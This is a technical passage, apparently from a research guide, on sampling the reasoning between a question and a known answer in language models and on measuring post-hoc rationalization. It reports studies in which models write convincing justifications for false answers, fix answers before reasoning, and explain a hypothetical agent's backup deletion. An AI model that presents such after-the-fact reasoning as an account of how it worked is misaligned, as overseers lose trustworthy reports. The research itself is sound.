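| carrying | none | 0.5 | |
| 95 | carrying | 0.9 | |
| 95 | rounding | 0.6 | |
| 95 | none | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| carrying | 95 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| carrying | 85 | 0.3 | 0.20 |

The first three rows describe forward generation, in which the method comes before the answer. They give "carrying, 95" a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and "rounding, 95" a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. By Bayes' rule, the posterior for carrying given 95 is therefore 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60. But when the model sees 95 and fills in the method, it gives carrying a probability of 0.9. The network computes this probability separately, from a different input, so it can differ from the posterior. About 900 of a thousand infills would carry, compared with 600 under the forward posterior, and drawing more infills wouldn't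 correct the proportion.

*Inconsistencies in Masked Language Models* (Young, Chen and You, 2023) compares how many numbers a model supplies with how many are needed to determine the probability of every text. With V possible tokens and L positions, V^L − 1 are needed. A left-to-right model supplies exactly that many, so its probabilities can't conflict in this way. A model that predicts one hidden token from all the others supplies L × (V^L − V^(L−1)), which is about 256 times as many as needed for a text of 256 tokens and a normal vocabulary. Hiding several tokens at once adds more. These numbers would all agree if the model had learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, but real models only approximate it.

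The inconsistencies in older models were large. Young and colleagues gave UL2-20B, a model that fills in masked stretches of text, multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They varied which parts of the text were masked while asking for the same answer, and any two versions disagreed 14% of the time on average. They tested RoBERTa with sets of four word pairs, such as "brown cats", "brown dogs", "white cats" and "white dogs", in the same sentence. Eight conditional probabilities connect the four pairs, and any seven of them determine the eighth. RoBERTa-large's value typically differed from the one calculated from the other seven by a factor of about 2.2.

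A year later, Wagner, Slavutsky and Abend (2024), in *CONTESTS*, calculated the joint probability of two neighbouring tokens in two ways, predicting either the left or the right one first. The results should be the same, but they differed in every model tested. Larger masked models tended to be more consistent. Left-to-right models, which had to fill the blanks by following a prompt, had larger discrepancies, and these grew with model size. Wagner and colleagues point out that a model's understanding of the task can contribute to these discrepancies, so the result may not carry over fully to FIM-trained models. But FIM training exposes a left-to-right model to the same problem by giving it a second way to assign a probability to the middle.

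These tests used pairs of words or short answers and models that are now old. The evidence is less direct for masked diffusion models and whole solutions. Horvitz and colleagues found that LLaDA solved 76.0% of GSM8K problems when it filled positions from left to right, but 53.4% when it could fill them in any order, partly because it then tended to fill in the answer before the reasoning. This gap doesn't prove that LLaDA's probabilities are inconsistent. Order shouldn't matter if a model samples exactly from consistent probabilities, but these runs used greedy decoding, which can give different results in different orders even when the probabilities are consistent.

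More recent work shows that infilling ability also depends on which gaps a model was trained to fill. Fujinuma and Sakaguchi (2026), in *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models*, point out that the instruction training of LLaDA and Dream, another diffusion model, masked only the responses. Both models were bad at filling gaps in prompts. In one example, LLaDA filled a gap in front of a question with only end-of-text tokens.

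Fujinuma and Sakaguchi then trained two copies of LLaDA on the same data, masking tokens only in the responses for one and throughout the text for the other. Each copy filled in missing parts of a prompt for grading text. The resulting grades had a correlation with human grades of 0.41 for response masking and 0.55 for full masking. So a model's architecture may allow it to fill any gap, but how well it does so depends on its training.

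Infilling reasoning matches training more closely than infilling prompts does, because the reasoning and the answer are both part of the response. But random masking usually leaves visible tokens scattered through a response, so training would almost never include a long unbroken gap with only the answer visible at the end. The model has to generalise to that pattern, and its probabilities there could be further from the posterior than its performance on typical gaps would suggest.

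A researcher can check the disagreement for a particular gap by using the same FIM-trained weights that wrote the middle to score it in normal order, running them over the prefix, middle and suffix. In the two-token example, the forward scores for carrying and rounding are 0.45 and 0.30, a ratio of 3 to 2, while the ratio among the infills is 9 to 1. If the model was trained with the prefix and suffix in either order, the researcher can also swap them and see whether the share of middles that carry stays the same. A diffusion model can produce a comparable forward score if the researcher reveals the text from left to right, though this takes a separate pass for every token.

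## Generating the middle with an ordinary left-to-right model

An ordinary left-to-right model can only continue a text, so the easiest way to get a middle from one is to put the answer in the prompt and ask for the steps. This takes one request and usually produces a readable middle. But these middles aren't sampled from the posterior, and methods that do sample from it, exactly or approximately, need more samples, more access to the model, or extra training.

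### Showing the answer in the prompt

The shortcut goes back at least to STaR ("self-taught reasoner"), a 2022 method for training a model on its own reasoning. *Learning to Reason in LLMs by Expectation Maximization* (Lee, Kveton and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model first tries a question without help. If it gets the answer wrong, the software adds the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and asks again, which is called the rationalization stage. Only reasoning that ends in the correct answer goes into the training data.

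In their experiments, Lee and colleagues used a hint that names the best answer and adds, "Your reasoning should explain and justify it." The model then samples from p(z | x, hint), which differs from the posterior p(z | x, y). With the hint, the model sees the answer before it writes the middle, whereas the posterior covers middles written before the model has seen the answer. For example, a model working out 36 + 59 without a hint might make a false start or check its result. The posterior includes such middles in proportion to how often the model would write them and still end at 95, but a model asked to justify 95 is probably less likely to write them.

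Discarding the texts that miss the answer doesn't solve this. Suppose the model would carry in 70% of its written sums without the hint and in 90% with it. It nearly always reaches 95 whether or not it carries, so the filter removes almost no texts, and about 90% of the remaining middles still include a carry.

Lee and colleagues compared four ways of collecting reasoning for training: one unaided attempt per question, up to five unaided attempts, the two stages of STaR, and giving the model the hint every time. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, for five rounds each. Always giving the hint led to the highest accuracy on new questions, even though STaR supplied more training examples.

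That makes the hint useful for training, but accuracy after training doesn't measure closeness to the posterior. The hinted reasoning also tended to be shorter. In one example, about how a broken bone heals, the untrained model went through all four options, as instructed, and wrongly chose adaptation. After training on hinted reasoning, it argued for the correct answer, cell division, without discussing the others. It may have learned to argue for one answer, which is what the hint leads a model to do.

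### Keeping the middles that reach the suffix

*Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) shows that sampling exactly from a left-to-right model's posterior is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known efficient solution. Quick adjustments to each next-token probability therefore aren't enough in general, but some cases can be easy, such as when the suffix is a single number.

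For short answers, a researcher can use rejection sampling:

1. Give the model only the prefix and let it write a middle and an ending.
2. Keep the middle if the ending matches the suffix, and discard it otherwise.
3. Repeat until there are enough middles.

The middles that remain are exact samples from the posterior. Each one takes 1 / p(y | x) attempts on average, where p(y | x) is the total probability of reaching the suffix through any middle. With the invented error rates for 36 + 59, the model reaches 95 with probability 0.958, so almost every attempt yields a usable middle. It reaches 85 with probability 0.0217, so each middle takes about 46 attempts.

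Researchers often limit the number of attempts. This affects which questions get any middles, though it doesn't bias the middles for a single question. With five attempts, the imaginary model would reach 85 only about 10% of the time. A collection of these infills would mostly cover answers the model reaches easily and leave out many of the mistakes that could help researchers tell routes apart.

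The model should write these middles with the same sampling settings it used for its answer. Greedy decoding, which STaR used, produces only one middle per prompt, so it can't show how common each route is.

Rejection sampling becomes impractical when the suffix has to match word for word. In another sample, the agent that deleted the backups might write a slightly different command, or delete the same folder two lines later. If the suffix is a number, the researcher can accept any wording that gives the same answer, but deciding which differences don't matter is harder if the suffix is a log.

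### Weighting the middles

Importance weighting keeps every middle but counts some more than others. If the model writes the middles from the prefix alone, each one gets the weight p(y | x, z), the probability of the suffix given the prefix and that middle. Calculating it takes one pass over the finished text and access to token probabilities. The researcher then divides each weight by the sum of all the weights.

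Suppose the suffix is "The answer is 95." and the model has written these five middles. The weights are invented.

| Middle | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1. 3 + 5 + 1 = 9. | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| 36 + 60 = 96, and 96 − 1 = 95. | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 6 + 9 = 15, write 5. 3 + 5 = 8. | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 36 + 60 = 96, and 96 + 1 = 97. | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 30 + 50 = 70. 6 + 9 = 15. 70 + 15 = 85. | 0.01 | 0.01 |

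The effective sample size estimates how many equally weighted samples would be as informative:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The weights sum to 1.83 and their squares to 1.5355, so the effective sample size is 1.83² / 1.5355, or about 2.2. Although the model wrote five middles, the estimate depends almost entirely on two of them.

Longer suffixes make this worse because the weight is a product with one factor per suffix token. If the same five numbers were instead the average probability of each suffix token, a ten-token suffix would raise each number to the tenth power.

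| Tokens in the suffix | Best weight divided by second best | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 9.8 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 304 | 1.0 |

When the middles are 100 tokens long, a single one has nearly all the weight, although its average probability per token is only slightly higher than the next one's. It may have more weight because its style matches the suffix, which is not evidence about the route. For the agent, a middle that names the deleted folder could easily outweigh one that gives a better reason without naming it.

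It therefore helps to score only the part of the suffix that matters, such as the number 95. *Predict, Don't Iterate* (2026), which ranks infills from diffusion models, scores only four to eight suffix tokens. The result is a posterior given only those tokens rather than the whole suffix.

If the suffix is unlikely, the sample may not include any suitable middles. Out of 100 middles for the sum, about two would lead to 85 on average, and about 11% of batches would contain none that do. The effective sample size doesn't reveal this. Five middles that each give the suffix a probability of 0.0001 have an effective sample size of 5, though none of them fits. Researchers should therefore look at the original weights as well as the shares. The estimate is also biased with a fixed number of samples, although *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes that it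 is consistent, meaning it approaches the right value as the number of samples grows.

Weighting can also correct for a hint. Let q(z) be the probability that the model writes middle z when it sees the answer in the prompt. The weight becomes:

w(z) = p(z | x) p(y | x, z) / q(z)

The model has to score each middle with and without the hint, so that middles the hint made too common count for less. This works well only if the hinted prompt often produces middles that are common in the posterior. A route that the hinted prompt almost never produces will probably be missing from the sample, and reweighting can't add it.

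Long middles are another difficulty. Zhou and colleagues point out that reasoning can run to thousands of tokens, which makes the ratio p(z | x) / q(z) vary enormously between texts. They replace the ratio with its per-token geometric mean, which makes the weights more stable but biases them.

Phan and colleagues found that the ratio tends to favour short texts, which partly explains why their guide's reasoning shrank to nothing. If the ratio for a typical token is 0.97, the ratio for a whole text is about 0.54 at 20 tokens and 0.002 at 200. The average ratio across all possible texts is still 1, but only because some rare texts have very large ratios, and a small sample usually misses them.

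Phan and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how abruptly the guide inserted the answer. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities, and it is zero when two distributions are the same. In one run, the divergence between the guide and the model without the answer was about 0.61 nats (units of natural logarithm) up to the final answer section and 42.5 nats within it.

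### Moving from one middle to the next

Markov chain Monte Carlo keeps one current middle and repeatedly considers replacing it. Phan and colleagues used this version:

1. Start with any middle, for example one written with a hint.
2. Have the model write a new middle from the prefix alone.
3. If the new middle reaches the answer, make it the current one. Otherwise, keep the old one.
4. Record the current middle and repeat.

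If the suffix can be more or less probable, rather than simply right or wrong, the software accepts the new middle with probability min(1, p(y | x, z_new) / p(y | x, z_old)). Repeated middles have to stay in the record because a middle that fits well should appear more often.

Finding a new middle that reaches the answer takes 1 / p(y | x) attempts on average, as in rejection sampling. But Phan and colleagues usually had a middle to train on even when the latest attempt had failed. On GSM8K, their method found correct reasoning for about 99% of the training problems, compared with 80% for STaR.

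The starting text can mislead someone studying routes. If the chain starts with a hinted middle and the answer is 85, there is about an 11% chance that 100 attempts will all fail to replace it. The record would then be a hundred copies of a middle written with the answer in the prompt. Researchers should discard everything before the first replacement and report the number of replacements.

Other chains cut the current text at a random point and have the model rewrite everything after the cut. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains why such chains rarely change the beginning. In a text of 200 tokens, only about 5% of cuts come early enough to change the tenth token. An early cut also discards most of what made the text fit, so the chain will probably reject the new version. In a sum, the first few tokens often determine the method. A chain whose text starts with "6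 + 9" could keep producing solutions that carry for a long time, even if solutions that round are just as probable.

The same paper suggests using an infilling model to propose the changes. A FIM-trained model could do this, and the acceptance step could correct for its inconsistent probabilities, as long as that step accounts for how likely the model was to propose each middle.

### Training a sampler

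Hu and colleagues do most of the computation in advance, by training a copy of the model to produce middles in proportion to the original model's probabilities. The training objective comes from generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. The copy's prompt contains both ends of the text, with the labels "Beginning", "End" and "Middle". The original model scores the complete text for each middle the copy writes.

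The objective compares the points where a middle could stop. Suppose the original model gives the text twice the probability with a longer version of the middle as with a shorter one. The copy should then be twice as likely to write the longer version and stop as to write the shorter version and stop. If every such comparison matches, the copy samples from the original model's posterior. The copy's weights have changed, but unlike an unrelated model, it is trained to reproduce the original's probabilities.

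Hu and colleagues first tested this on a task with a known distribution, asking a model for random whole numbers from 0 to 100. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence between the model's distribution and a uniform one from 3.37 to about 0.0001. A standard reinforcement learning method that maximises reward also taught the model to give valid numbers, but it produced some far more often than others. Rewarding middles for reaching the answer could similarly train the model to settle on one route and neglect the others.

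They then had GPT-2 Large fill in the fourth sentence of five-sentence stories, using 900 stories for training and 100 for testing. On a measure of similarity to the human-written sentence, GFlowNet training scored 0.184, compared with 0.094 for ordinary fine-tuning and 0.081 for prompting. These scores show that the infills were better, but they don't measure how close the infills were to the posterior, because people wrote the reference sentences.

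None of the original models gave high probabilities to plausible stories, so Hu and colleagues first fine-tuned one on the stories. The resulting posterior is for the fine-tuned model, which would be a problem for a claim about the model before fine-tuning. They also ended training with a reward temperature of 0.85. If the temperature works as it does in their sentence-continuation experiment, it makes common middles more common than they should be, changing odds of 10 to 1 into about 15 to 1.

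Their largest models had 6 billion parameters, and they say that finding good middles during training is still an open problem when the possibilities are more complex. A sampler can't learn to produce a route at the right frequency if that route never appears during training.

### Steering middles as the model writes them

Importance weighting waits until a middle is finished before checking whether it fits. Sequential Monte Carlo checks along the way. As *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes it, the software works on many partial texts at once and repeats three steps:

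1. Add a token to each text.
2. Update the weight of each text.
3. If the effective sample size is too low, draw a new set of texts according to the weights, copying some and dropping others.

The difficulty is estimating how likely an unfinished middle is to lead to the suffix. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) train a "twist function" to do this in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. For infilling, the ideal twist is proportional to the probability of reaching the suffix from the partial text, summed over all the ways the middle could continue.

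Writing ψ_t for the twist after t tokens and q for the distribution that proposes each token, the weight update at each step before the last is:

w_t = [p(z_t | x, z_1…z_(t−1)) / q(z_t | x, z_1…z_(t−1))] × [ψ_t / ψ_(t−1)]

The first ratio corrects for the way the software chose the token. The second rises or falls as the suffix becomes more or less likely. If the suffix is 85, a good twist would soon drop texts that begin with "36 + 60", because rounding almost never leads there. It would keep those that begin with "6 + 9 = 15, write 5", some of which will omit the carry. At the last step, the actual probability of the suffix replaces the estimate, so a poor twist wastes samples but doesn't change the posterior they are meant to follow.

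A poor twist can still ruin a small run by dropping a route too early. Copying also produces finished middles that share the same beginning. If a hundred middles all continue copies of one early text, their agreement on the method is weak evidence that the method is common.

Zhao and colleagues tested infilling on a small model of children's stories. The prefix was "Once upon a time, there was a", the middle was 15 tokens long and the suffix was 10. They compared several trained samplers on 2,000 suffixes, taking one middle at a time without the copying step. The best sampler was trained directly with distributional policy gradient. Its KL divergence was 13.27 nats on its own middles and 4.90 nats on middles from the posterior. The second figure means that the sampler typically gave a true posterior middle about 1/130 of the probability it should have. Steering many texts at once should reduce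 the error, but these results give little reason to trust a single sample from a trained infiller, even for 15 tokens.

To measure these errors, Zhao and colleagues needed exact samples from the posterior. They let the model write 25 tokens and treated the first 15 as the middle and the last 10 as the suffix, which makes the middle an exact sample from the posterior for that suffix. A researcher can test any infilling method the same way, by having the model write out many sums, hiding the middles, infilling them, and comparing how often each route appears in the hidden middles and in the infilled ones. This tests only how accurately the method samples, because the model wrote out all of these sums.

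An exact sample also makes it possible to bound the sampling error for a particular suffix. Sequential Monte Carlo estimates p(y | x), and the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. If the software includes one exact posterior sample among the texts and keeps it through every round of copying, the logarithm is too high on average. The difference between the two averages is an upper limit on the sampling error, measured as the sum of the KL divergences in both directions.

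For the answer 85, the true value is log 0.0217, or about −3.83. If repeated runs gave averages of −3.88 and −3.78, the total error would be at most about 0.1 nats. With more texts, the two averages move closer together. Without an exact sample for the suffix, the researcher has only the lower average, which could be far too low without the researcher being able to tell. Rejection sampling can supply the exact sample when the suffix is a short answer.

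### Choosing a method

For a sum or a multiple-choice question, rejection sampling is usually the best first choice because it is exact and needs only the model's text output. The other methods are more useful when the model rarely reaches the suffix or when the suffix's wording matters. All the methods except the hinted prompt target the posterior over written middles, so none can show that the model used the same steps to answer directly.

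| Method | Access needed | Cost | Closeness to the posterior | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the prompt | Text only | One generation per middle | Unknown | To collect possible routes or starting texts |
| Rejection sampling | Text only | About 1 / p(y \| x) generations per middle | Exact | For short answers the model reaches fairly often |
| Importance weighting | Token probabilities | One generation and at least one scoring pass per middle | Improves with more samples, but one may dominate | For short suffixes whose exact wording matters |
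| Markov chain Monte Carlo | Text only if the answer is right or wrong, otherwise token probabilities | Many generations, with repeats | Improves with more steps, but the chain may get stuck | To keep a usable middle at every step, or to correct an infilling model's proposals |
| GFlowNet training | Weights | Training, then one generation per middle | Depends on the training | For many similar questions |
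| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | Weights, to train the twist | Training, then many partial texts at once | Improves with more texts, and two-sided bounds can limit the error | For rare suffixes, or when the sampling error has to be measured |

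## Measuring how far the known ending shapes the completion

Every method for producing a middle uses the known ending, either to guide the text or to decide which texts to keep. Anchoring is the measured dependence of a middle on the visible answer. Strong anchoring can mean that the model is justifying an answer it was given (post-hoc rationalization). It can also mean that the method is working, because an infill has to take the ending into account.

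### Three measures of anchoring

*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, by Peng, Chen and colleagues, defines three measures for reasoning that a model writes with the answer in its prompt. The researchers took 10,000 questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and used a larger model, Qwen3-Max, to prepare an answer to each. Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 was then given each question and its answer, and wrote the reasoning between them. The answers are complete chatbot responses rather than single numbers, which affects how to interpret the scores.

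As before, x is the question, z the reasoning and y the answer. Lexical anchoring is the share of the answer's own vocabulary that turns up in the reasoning:

lexical = Σ_w idf(w) min(n_z(w), n_y(w)) / Σ_w idf(w) n_y(w)

The sums run over content words w that are in the answer but not in the question. Here n_z(w) and n_y(w) are the number of times w occurs in the reasoning and the answer, respectively, and idf(w) gives rare words more weight.

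Trajectory anchoring measures how much more certain the model is about each next token when it can see the answer. It uses entropy, H, which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 bit when it is evenly split between two tokens. For reasoning of T tokens:

trajectory = (1/T) Σ_t [H(z_t | x, z_1…z_(t−1)) − H(z_t | x, y, z_1…z_(t−1))]

Suppose a middle has three tokens, with entropies of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.8 bits without the answer and 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7 bits with it. The differences are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, so trajectory anchoring is their average, 1.3 / 3, or about 0.43 bits. Measuring every token of a long text takes a lot of compute, so Peng and colleagues measured the difference at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through.

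Probabilistic anchoring measures how much the reasoning helps the model predict the answer. Writing ℓ for the average log-probability (base 2) of the answer's tokens:

probabilistic = [ℓ(y | x, z) − ℓ(y | x)] / −ℓ(y | x)

Results below 0 count as 0. If the reasoning raises ℓ from −4 to −1 bits per token, the typical probability of an answer token rises from 1/16 to 1/2. The score is 3 / 4 = 0.75, meaning that the reasoning has removed three-quarters of the original surprise.

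### Telling the model to hide the answer

Peng and colleagues tried to reduce anchoring by telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end. They also tried a harsher version of this instruction that included threats. In another approach, they had the model first write an outline of labelled steps, such as planning, inference and backtracking. The outline could include a step like "calculate the ratio" but not the ratio's value. The model could see the answer throughout, including while it wrote the outline.

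| Instruction | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Traces in the "Reason" zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write the reasoning | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Don't reveal the answer | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Don't reveal the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Write an outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

The instructions to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words, but trajectory anchoring went up. The outline lowered all three scores.

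The researchers scaled these scores so that zero is the average for reasoning written from the question alone and 50 is the median of the averages for the four methods in the table. Scores near 50 are therefore typical by design and don't mean that the answer determined half the reasoning. Before rescaling, the average entropy difference was 0.315 for the default prompt, 0.347 for the harsher instruction, 0.228 for the outline and 0.023 for reasoning written without the answer. The default probabilistic score of 52.3 corresponds to a raw score of only about 0.06, because knowing the reasoning helps little in predicting the exact wording of a long response. For a short answer like 95, the raw score could easily be close to 1.

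The researchers also defined the "Reason" zone themselves. A trace falls in it if its trajectory and probabilistic scores are both below 50, which they interpret as resembling forward reasoning. Comparing a different set of methods would move the cut-off. A vague text that barely used the answer could also fall in the zone, although the researchers checked that the outlined reasoning still aimed at the right kind of response.

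Peng and colleagues explain the failure of suppression by analogy with people who are told not to think of a white bear and then think of it more. The model may have to keep track of the answer to avoid revealing it. This is plausible, but the measures use only output probabilities, so they can't confirm it.

The increase is also less certain than it appears in the table. With Qwen3-8B as the scoring model, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain instruction and to 50.4 with the harsher one. The lexical scores were identical to those for the 4B model, which suggests that the 8B model rescored the same texts rather than writing new ones. An earlier version of the work used another measure, on which suppression also seemed to increase the answer's influence. Most of that effect disappeared in a cleaner rerun, and the researchers dropped the measure, partly because it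 depended heavily on text length. The results give good reason to doubt that hiding the answer removes its influence, but weaker reason to think that hiding it generally increases that influence.

### Why a correct sample also depends on the answer

A perfect sample from the posterior can be strongly anchored. The imaginary model carries in 70% of its written sums, rounds in 20% and recalls the result in 10%, so the uncertainty about its route is 1.16 bits. Given the answer 95, the posterior is almost the same as the prior and the uncertainty is 1.17 bits, so a perfect sampler would show no anchoring where it chooses a route. Given 85, the probability of carrying is 97% and the uncertainty falls to 0.23 bits, so the sampler would show 0.92 bits of anchoring there. This anchoring isn't rationalization, because 85 is evidence that the model omitted a carry.

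Anchoring alone doesn't prove rationalization. Peng and colleagues want training data for models that will have to reason without the answer, so any difference from unaided reasoning is a drawback for their purpose. Horvitz and colleagues expect some difference because they want reasoning from the posterior. For a researcher who wants evidence about how a model reached an answer, the useful baseline is reasoning that the model wrote without seeing the answer and that still led to it.

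The individual measures have other weaknesses. Lexical anchoring can give genuine derivations opposite scores. "36 + 60 = 96, and 96 − 1 = 95" gets the maximum because it contains 95, while the carrying method gets 0 if it stops at "3 + 5 + 1 = 9". Probabilistic anchoring is high for any text that makes the answer easy to predict, whether it derives 95 or only states it.

Trajectory anchoring can be zero even when seeing the answer reverses the model's choice of method. Suppose the model would carry with probability 0.9 without the answer, but round with probability 0.9 when it sees the answer, 97. The entropy is 0.47 bits in both cases, so the difference is zero. KL divergence, which compares the probabilities themselves, would be about 2.5 bits. Peng and colleagues also calculated KL divergence and found a similar pattern: 0.96 for the default, 1.00 and 0.99 for the two suppression prompts,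 and 0.65 for the outline.

The measures are still useful for comparing prompts or checking whether the suffix had any effect. If anchoring is close to zero on all of them, including KL divergence, the infill is probably much like what the model would have written without the suffix. But none of them compares the infill with the computation the model uses to answer directly.

### When a diffusion model fills in its answer first

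A masked diffusion model can produce an infilled completion even when nobody supplies an answer. If it can fill positions in any order, it may generate the answer early and then generate the reasoning that appears before it in the text.

Horvitz and colleagues give an example in which glasses cost $5, every second glass costs 60% of that, and a customer buys 16. The correct total is $64. By the tenth step, LLaDA had filled in the answer 48, with the reasoning still masked. By the twentieth, it had added "$30 + $18 = 48", and only afterwards did it fill in the calculations for the 30 and the 18. In the finished text, eight full-price glasses cost 6 × $5 = $30, and eight discounted glasses cost 5 × $3.60 = $18. The 6 and the 5 correspond to nothing in the problem, but they make the total 48.

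On 500 GSM8K problems with 128 positions, LLaDA's answer appeared at step 17 on average when the model could fill positions in any order, compared with step 84 when it worked from left to right. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, found that the number of positions matters. They counted a response as answer-first if the model fixed its answer before half of the reasoning. On harder mathematics problems with 512 positions, 73.9% of LLaDA-8B's responses were answer-first, and the model typically filled 77% of the reasoning positions after the answer. With 1,024 positions, the share filled after the answer fell to 2%. For Dream-7B, which its developers adapted from a left-to-right model, that share was 2% or less at every length.

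Asking for reasoning didn't prevent the problem. On GSM8K, adding "Let's think step by step" raised LLaDA's answer-first rate from 15.9% to 24.5%.

The difficulty of the problem also affects when the model fills in the answer. In *Thinking Out of Order*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaDA to put the answer before the reasoning in a set of arithmetic problems. It filled in the answer at about step 10 of 256 for problems that added three numbers, but at about step 203 for formulas with nested operations. LLaDA assigned lower confidence to the harder answers, so the sampler left them until later. Despite the delay, only one of its answers at the hardest level was correct.

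If a model settles on its answer first, the reasoning it fills in later can't have contributed to that answer, though the model may still have computed similar steps in its activations. Yeom and colleagues warn against treating an early answer as a guess, because each step runs the whole question through the network. Left-to-right models may also settle on an answer before they write their reasoning, and researchers can look for signs of this in the models' activations.

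Addition is a clearer case, because the correct order is known. When the two digits in a column add up to 9, any carry from the right passes to the left. A digit to the left of a long run of such columns therefore depends on digits far to the right. Kim and No (2026), in *The Confidence Shortcut*, tested LLaDA-8B Base on 200 sums with runs of 28 such columns. The model got 8.5% of the sums wrong when it filled in the digits it was most confident about first, but none when it worked from right to left.

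Kim and No also trained small models only on addition. One of them learned from partly completed sums, with its own confidence determining the order in which digits were filled in. In 751 test cases, this model filled in the digit just left of the run before any digit within it. Every time, its digit matched a shortcut that assumes the carry into the column equals the carry out. The shortcut gave the right digit 441 times and the wrong one 310 times.

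A middle that tracks the carry through the whole run would fit the 441 correct digits perfectly, but it would almost certainly misdescribe what the model did. Only the 310 errors reveal the shortcut. The suffix 85 has the same advantage over 95, although that error was invented and these were measured.

### Changing the ending

Researchers can also test the influence of the suffix by replacing it with a false one. If the model answered 95, they ask it to fill the same gap with the ending changed to a likely mistake, such as 85, and then to a less likely one, such as 61. Readers or a judge model then rate the completions without knowing which ending is true. It is best to hide the final number from them, since it would reveal which endings are false.

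*When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) contains prompts that could serve as a template. One has a model rewrite the explanation of a multiple-choice answer so that it supports a different option. Another then has a model identify which option the new explanation leads to.

If the judge accepts middles written for false endings as often as those written for true ones, a convincing middle is no evidence that the ending is true, let alone that the model took that route. If the middles written for false endings contain visible mistakes, checking the steps has some value. Any genuine route to 85 has to contain a mistake, so these mistakes don't show that the sampler is faulty. The sampler has failed if it produces a middle that correctly derives 95 before the given ending of 85, because the suffix then had little effect on the middle.

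*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (Devasier, 2026) applied a version of this control to fact-checking. LLaDA-8B received a claim and evidence, with the wrong verdict already in place, and filled in a justification of about 48 tokens. According to a judge model, 44% of the justifications contradicted the verdict and supported the correct one. Another 37% defended the wrong verdict with faulty logic, 13% invented facts, and 6% failed in other ways. In one case, the claim gave the correct date for Amy Coney Barrett's confirmation to the US Supreme Court. LLaDA rejected that date and gave one a month earlier, although the evidence contained no dates.

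Devasier then removed words such as "true" and "false" from these justifications and had LLaDA predict the verdict from them. LLaDA was right 57.3% of the time, compared with 97.1% with justifications written by people. For claims that were true, its accuracy with the infilled justifications was only 17.2%. Many of the infills were evidently convincing enough to mislead the model that wrote them. The experiment covers one model and short texts, but it shows that a supplied ending can lead a model to write a usable argument for something false.

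A researcher could make the same swap for the agent that deleted the backups by changing the log so that the agent deletes a folder of current work, then asking the model for the missing reason again. If the model explains that deletion just as smoothly, its explanation of the backup deletion deserves little trust.

### Removing the ending or changing the model

In the no-suffix control, the model writes from the prefix alone, with the same sampling settings. The researcher should keep both the full set of middles and the subset that reaches the suffix. The subset is a rejection sample from the posterior, so comparing it with the full set shows how much knowing the answer should change the mix of routes. A diffusion model should write these middles from left to right, because otherwise it may fix an answer early and then fill in the middle to fit it.

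The table continues the example of the imaginary model. The first two rows come from the invented rates used earlier, and the last two are also invented.

| Middles | Share that carry, suffix 95 | Share that carry, suffix 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Written without the suffix, all | 70% | 70% |
| Written without the suffix, only those that reach it | 69% | 97% |
| Infilled by the same model | 90% | 97% |
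| Infilled by an unrelated model | 90% | 40% |

Knowing that the answer is 95 should hardly change the share of completions that carry, but infilling raises it to 90%. The infilling method causes that increase, so it isn't evidence about the model. For 85, infilling changes the share much more, from 70% to 97%, which is exactly the change the posterior requires. The infilled completions for 85 are therefore more trustworthy than those for 95, even though the shift is larger.

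With 100 middles in each set, the 21-point difference for 95 would be nearly four times its standard error, so this control can require little sampling for short sums. It requires a lot of sampling for 85, which the model rarely reaches.

The unrelated model should get the same prefix, suffix and instructions. In the table, it also carries in 90% of its infills for 95, which suggests that carrying is the usual way to explain a sum. It behaves differently for 85, perhaps because it makes other mistakes when it writes out sums. If so, the 97% is specific to how the first model writes.

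Clear differences like this may be uncommon, since Mayne and colleagues found other models' explanations almost as useful as a model's own. A researcher should therefore expect similar results from the two models and decide in advance how large a difference would be meaningful.

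## Testing the completion against the model's behaviour

A researcher can test an infilled completion in five ways that require only prompting the model and reading its output. These tests can rule out some accounts of how the model reached its answer, but different computations can produce the same behaviour, so a completion can pass all five without describing what the model computed.

### Deleting a step the model wrote

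Researchers can compare an infill with the true middle only when the model wrote out its reasoning, because a direct answer doesn't show one. With written reasoning, they can check a sampler by hiding the middles, infilling them and comparing the mix of routes with the originals. They can also use this procedure to test individual infills, by deleting a step or the whole method from each solution that the model wrote without seeing the answer. They then count how often the infill takes the same route as the deleted text, ignoring differences in wording.

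A single missing step can be very easy to restore. If a solution reads "36 + 60 = 96. 96 − 1 = 95. The answer is 95" and the second sentence is removed, almost any infiller will restore it. Recovering the sentence shows that the surrounding text made it predictable. It doesn't show that the model needed the sentence to reach 95.

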